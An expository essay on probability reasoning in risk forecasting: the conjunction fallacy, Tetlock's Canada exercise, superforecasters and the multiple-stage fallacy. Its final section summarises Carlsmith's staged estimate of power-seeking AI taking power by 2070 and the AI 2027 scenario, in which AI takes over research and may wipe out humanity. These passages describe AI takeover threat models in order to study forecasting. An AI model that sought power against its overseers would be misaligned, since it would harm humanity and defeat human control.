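|---|---|
| The flight home from Thailand | $17.19 |
| The flights in both directions | $13.90 |
| The complete trip | $7.44 |

Insurance for the complete trip includes the flight home, so it should be worth at least as much, yet the students offered less than half as much for it. The pattern resembles the flood result, but the students were giving prices rather than probabilities. A student might pay more to insure a flight because an attack on an aeroplane is more frightening, not because it seems more likely. Johnson and colleagues describe the purchases in their studies as hypothetical, although they say examples from real insurance markets suggest the same effects.

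Yudkowsky infers from the flood and Poland questions that vivid threats draw money away from general defences. He suggests that people might pay more for diplomacy to stop China from waging nanotechnological war than for an engineering defence against nanotechnological attack from anyone. He would value settling space even more highly because it protects against many kinds of disaster. He cites the security expert Bruce Schneier, who observed that the US government was guarding particular targets against "movie-plot scenarios" of terrorism at the expense of emergency services that could respond to any disaster.

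None of the experiments measured public spending, and Schneier's remark is an observation about policy. The inference is plausible, but it also depends on how well each defence works. A general defence covers more cases, so it is the better purchase if it works about as well and costs about the same. But a treaty that reliably stopped the most likely attacker could be worth more than a shield that might not stop anyone.

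Yudkowsky also applies the idea to reassurance. Someone may argue that a technology is safe because of A, B, C, D and E, when the failure of any one of them could end in extinction. If each has a 90% chance of holding and they are independent, all five hold only 59% of the time, even though the list sounds thorough. But if any one of the five would be enough to prevent the disaster, the chance that all of them fail is one in 100,000, and a longer list justifies more confidence. The experiments did not test either kind of reassurance.

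Yudkowsky connects both inferences to an older finding by Tversky and Kahneman that people overestimate the chance that many things will all happen and underestimate the chance that at least one of many will. If seven independent events each have a 90% chance, all seven will happen about 48% of the time, and if each has a 10% chance, at least one will happen about 52% of the time. He suggests that this finding may help explain why only 44% of new businesses survive for four years, since founders need many things to go right. The survival rate is weak evidence for that explanation because it doesn't include what the founders expected.

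He argues that human extinction is the second kind of event, because any one of many causes would be enough, including some that nobody has foreseen. A question about extinction from any cause is therefore like the plain flood question, where people may give a low answer because few causes come to mind. Elsewhere in the chapter he quotes a 1962 study of people living on flood plains, who seemed to treat the worst flood they had recently experienced as the worst they needed to worry about. A longer historical record can correct that habit for floods, but humanity has no record of its own extinction. The comparison therefore gives a reason to suspect that estimates of extinction risk are too low, but it doesn't show by how much.

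## Detailed scenarios in forecasts of global risk

Despite the results from Istanbul, Tversky and Kahneman say that a scenario can stimulate the imagination, show that an outcome is feasible, or set bounds on its probability. They object to using scenarios as the main tool for assigning probabilities. Their examples are a serious nuclear accident on American soil and an Islamist revolution in Saudi Arabia, events for which forecasters have few past cases to count and usually work from stories.

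Under the conjunction rule, the probability of a scenario is a lower bound on the probability of any broader event that includes it. If an engineer has good reason to put the chance of an earthquake breaking a dam and drowning more than 1,000 people at 0.5% a year, the chance of such a flood from any cause must be at least 0.5% a year. The scenario doesn't set an upper bound, because it leaves out other causes, such as hurricanes.

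One of their objections is that adding causes and motives makes a story more convincing but less probable, as the invasion of Poland did for the forecasters. A lawyer may strengthen a case this way by guessing at a missing motive, and a political analyst may strengthen a scenario by filling in plausible consequences. The other, less familiar objection is that thinking in scenarios favours an outcome that follows from a series of likely steps, such as a plan's success, over an equally probable outcome that could happen in many unlikely ways, such as the plan's failure.

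### One way to succeed and seven ways to fail

A plan that depends on seven independent steps, each with a 90% chance of working, will succeed about 48% of the time.

Failure is slightly more likely than success, but it is harder to tell as a single story because the plan can fail at any of seven steps. It has a 48% chance of succeeding at every step. It has a 10% chance of failing at the first step, a 9% chance of getting past the first and failing at the second, an 8.1% chance of getting as far as the third and failing there, and so on down to 5.3% for the last. A planner who compares these eight outcomes will find success almost five times as likely as the most likely failure, and may forget to add the failures up.

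The same arithmetic applies to a catastrophe that could happen in several ways. If the routes to it are independent and have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, then

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

If an outcome can happen in twenty independent ways, each with a 2% chance, its total probability is about 33%. A critic may be right that one of them is far-fetched, but that barely lowers the total.

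The chance that at least one danger occurs depends heavily on whether the dangers are independent. If seven dangers of 10% each stem from one underlying cause and always occur together, the chance of at least one is 10%, but if no two can happen together, it is 70%. The formula will also give too high an answer if a forecaster lengthens the list by describing one danger several times in different words.

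### Experts imagine the end of Canada

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent almost twenty years collecting forecasts from political experts for his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). In one exercise, which Collins describes in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, he asked them whether Canada would break up, at a time when Quebec's separatists were seeking independence. The experts' probabilities for the basic question added up to 1.0, as they should. Tetlock then split the possible futures into many smaller scenarios combining separatist election victories, referendum results, economic downturns and different levels of acrimony. When the experts gave a probability to each, the total averaged 1.58.

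The experts whom Tetlock called foxes did worst, with an average total of 2.09. Foxes draw on many ideas and change their minds fairly readily, while hedgehogs explain most things with one big idea. The foxes had forecast better than the hedgehogs in the rest of the study, but their willingness to consider other possibilities seems to have hurt them here, because they could see how almost any scenario might happen.

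Expertise did not protect forecasters from this error either. According to LeCompte, in *Expert Political Judgment*, imagining a scenario raised its perceived likelihood more for experts than for well-informed outsiders, and more when the scenario involved change than when things stayed the same. Adding detail strengthened the effect. An Econlib (2006) account, which also covers a similar exercise on the Japanese economy, identifies foxes who specialized in the topic as the most prone to the error.

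A total above 100% is not necessarily a conjunction error. An expert might give a break-up a 25% chance, then give 10% to each of five separate ways it could happen. The five add up to 50%, but none breaks the conjunction rule because none exceeds 25%. Tetlock's totals are closer to the unpacking effect in support theory, although a vivid story about one cause could produce either mistake.

Scaling the numbers back until they add up to 100% doesn't restore the original forecast. Suppose an expert starts with a 75% chance that Canada stays together and a 25% chance that it breaks up. After the exercise, the expert still gives a 75% chance of staying together, but the ways of breaking up now add up to 83%, for a total of 158%. Scaling everything down makes the chance of a break-up about 53%, more than double the original figure, although the expert has learned nothing new about Canada.

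LeCompte reports that when Tetlock confronted the experts with their totals, the hedgehogs tended to return to their first forecasts, while the foxes moved towards the probabilities they had given during the exercise. Collins adds that this shift reduced the foxes' accuracy to the hedgehogs' level. The evidence on accuracy is limited, however. Quebec's voters rejected independence in 1995 by only 50.6% to 49.4%, so a forecaster who had given separation a high probability was not obviously foolish.

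These results complicate Yudkowsky's advice that the forecasters who saw only the break in US–Soviet relations should think of reasons why it might happen. That should help someone who has overlooked the main causes. But someone who keeps inventing causes, and gives each a few percent because it doesn't sound impossible, can end up with an estimate that is much too high. *The limits of forecasting methods in anticipating rare events* treats scenario planning as a way of preparing for the future rather than forecasting it, which avoids this problem because no one assigns probabilities to the scenarios.

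### Do better forecasters make the same mistakes?

Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers later ran a team in a forecasting tournament sponsored by IARPA, a research agency for US intelligence. They called their most accurate participants superforecasters. Some of their training directly addressed the problem with the Canada forecasts by teaching people to use decision trees, avoid incoherent scenarios, and check that probabilities for a complete set of outcomes did not add up to more than 100%.

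Tetlock (2015), in *Edge Master Class 2015*, describes a test with the same structure as the flood question. One group of forecasters judged how likely Bashar al-Assad was to lose the presidency of Syria within six months, and another group judged the same question for twelve months. Anyone who leaves within six months has also left within twelve, so a departure within twelve months must be at least as likely. The test used separate groups because people who see both questions nearly always notice this.

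Tetlock explains that someone who thinks only about the forces acting on Assad may decide that he is "somewhat fragile" and give him a 65% chance of surviving, whether the period is six months or twelve. If the danger were the same in each half-year, a 65% chance of surviving six months would mean a 42% chance of surviving twelve. The superforecasters did adjust their answers for the period, though not enough, and they did much better than ordinary forecasters.

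Mellers said in the same discussion that the team had also given superforecasters many problems like Kahneman and Tversky's. Some superforecasters made the usual errors, but far fewer than other people did. Kahneman, who was there, said he had perhaps been too pessimistic about training. The effect of the training is still hard to isolate, because the superforecasters were a selected group and many spent ten or more hours a week on the tournament. Tetlock said finding out which parts of the training mattered would take a larger tournament with controlled experiments.

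The Assad test assesses forecasters as a group. Checking a single forecaster requires asking for several linked probabilities. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) includes a way to do this with AI forecasters. The method uses the chance of A, the chance of B if A happens, and the chance of both, which should equal the product of the first two.

An imaginary trader then looks for three consistent probabilities that would score better than the forecaster's own by the same amount, whatever happens. This guaranteed gain measures how inconsistent the forecaster is, and it can be calculated before anyone knows whether A or B will happen.

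Suppose a forecaster gives an earthquake a 10% chance, a deadly flood a 10% chance if the earthquake happens, and the two together a 3.1% chance. The first two estimates imply 1% for the last. With a logarithmic scoring rule, the trader's probabilities are about 10.7%, 16.5% and 1.8%. The method adjusts all three estimates rather than only the one for the combined event. The new figures are consistent with each other but may still be inaccurate.

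### The multiple-stage fallacy

In early 2016, Yudkowsky warned on Facebook that trying to avoid conjunction errors by writing out a scenario's stages and multiplying their probabilities often makes the final estimate too low. He had once called this mistake the "Conjunction Fallacy Fallacy", a name Loosemore had given to a different complaint ten years earlier, and he now renamed it the multiple-stage fallacy. A person commits it by dividing an event into many stages, giving each a moderate probability, and treating the tiny product as a finding.

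Yudkowsky's main example was a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015, Silver listed six stages Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination, and gave him a 50% chance at each. Multiplying the six chances gives about 1.6%, which Silver rounded to 2%. By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four of the stages. Silver's method implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets gave Trump a 74% chance of winning the nomination, and he went on to win it.

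Yudkowsky objected that each probability should assume success at all the earlier stages. Someone who imagines Trump winning the early contests should also imagine having been wrong about his appeal to voters. As an invented example, suppose that in August 2015 Trump was equally likely to be a strong candidate, with a 90% chance of passing each stage, or a weak one, with a 10% chance. His overall chance at any one stage would be 50%, as Silver said. But his chance of passing all six would be about 27%, because a strong candidate would pass all six more than half the time. After four successes, he would almost certainly be a strong candidate, with an 81% chance of passing the last two.

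Yudkowsky thinks that people find this adjustment hard even when they know they should make it, because imagining a surprise changes their minds less than seeing one does. He adds that forecasters may overlook ways of reaching the outcome that skip some of the stages, and that people avoid probabilities close to 0% or 100%. Each extra stage therefore pushes the estimate down, and a sceptic can make it almost as low as they like by adding more. If ten stages each have a 95% chance, the outcome has a 60% chance, but a cautious forecaster who gives each stage 80% will arrive at 11%.

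Silver's forecast is suggestive evidence for this, but it is only one forecast, and events with a 2% chance sometimes happen. Yudkowsky allows that a low estimate in August might not have been crazy. The comparison with the markets also isn't quite fair to Silver. The 74% reflected everything that had happened by the spring, while Silver had to average over all the ways Trump might have passed the first four stages, including narrow escapes that would have left him weaker.

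The warning is compatible with Yudkowsky's earlier advice in "Burdensome Details". Under the conjunction rule, adding a detail can't make a story more probable, but the rule doesn't determine how much less probable the story becomes. A detail that is almost certain, given the rest of the story, barely lowers the story's probability.

### In defence of stages

Yudkowsky also attacked Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics will work, meaning that people frozen after death will one day be revived. He called it an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious example" of the fallacy. Kaufman replied that each of his probabilities already assumed that nothing had gone wrong earlier, but that he had not made this clear enough. He said he had left out alternative routes on purpose because he thought one was far more likely than the rest. He also objected to the hint that he wanted cryonics to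 fail, since two friends had almost convinced him that it would work before he made the estimate.

Kaufman wanted to see more examples of people estimating in stages, and whether it had helped them, before anyone called the method a fallacy. Another commenter thought the name caused confusion because it could refer either to particular mistakes or to any estimate made in stages. A critic who uses the second meaning can dismiss an estimate without finding anything wrong with it. This objection seems right, because multiplying conditional probabilities is a correct way to find the probability of a sequence, and the mistakes Yudkowsky describes are all in the numbers or the choice of stages.

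One reader who partly sided with Yudkowsky explained why good intentions may not be enough. Kaufman's figures implied only about a 3% chance that the early part, getting frozen and staying frozen, would go well. If it did, the most likely reason might be that cryonics had become a large and successful industry, which would also reduce most of the later dangers. Kaufman had to adjust about thirty probabilities for possibilities like this one.

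The discussion's only evidence of how the method performs is an anecdote from a participant in the Good Judgment Project, Tetlock and Mellers's tournament team. The participant said that the top forecasters used stages all the time and that nobody thought the results inaccurate. Those forecasters may have used fewer stages and more careful numbers than most people. They also got regular feedback on their forecasts, which nobody can get for a single event decades away.

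### Two forecasts about AI

Forecasts of catastrophe from artificial intelligence include examples of both styles. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made one of the best-known staged estimates in his 2021 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* He considered the possibility that AI systems whose aims differ from their designers' will take power from humanity by 2070. He estimated the probability of each stage assuming that the earlier stages had happened.

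| Stage | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Building powerful AI agents becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% | 21% |
| Some unsafe systems seek power in ways that do great damage | 65% | 14% |
| The problem grows until humanity loses power altogether | 40% | 5.4% |
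| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith avoided the simplest form of Yudkowsky's first mistake by using conditional probabilities. It is harder to tell whether he adjusted them enough. Moving each of the six probabilities halfway to certainty, so that 40% becomes 70% and 80% becomes 90%, raises their product from 5% to 29%. Few people could confidently say that the original numbers were closer to the truth. Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10% in 2022, and Nate Soares, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in a review of the report that the risk was far higher.

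New evidence about one stage can also affect the others. A reader who is now sure that powerful AI agents will be possible by 2070 could replace the 65% with 100%, which would raise the total to about 8%. But that reader has probably also learned something about how companies build these systems and how well they control them, so the later numbers should change too, perhaps in either direction.

The 5% also covers only one route to catastrophe, leaving out catastrophes that people cause by deliberately misusing AI and anything that happens after 2070. Someone who quotes it as the total risk from AI makes the same mistake as the planner who considered one way of failing and ignored the other six. The stages do help people who disagree about the total find the source of their disagreement, because anyone who thinks 5% is far too low or too high has to say which of the six numbers to change.

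In April 2025, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario of the kind that Tversky and Kahneman warned about. It tells a story, largely month by month, in which AI systems take over AI research and quickly become far more capable than people. Along the way, China steals a leading American model. The story then splits into two endings, one in which AI wipes out humanity and one in which people slow down and keep control.

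The full sequence of events is extremely unlikely to happen as written, because it has dozens of details and each could turn out differently. The broader claim that AI could become dangerous within a few years survives this objection, since it could come true without any theft by China. The objection does apply to readers who finish the story more certain about the date or the theft than the evidence for each justifies. Kokotajlo and his colleagues compared their exercise to the American military's war games over Taiwan, which are useful for the questions they raise even if no war follows the script. The details help with this because a planner who has to decide what happens next may notice a problem that they would miss with only a general warning.
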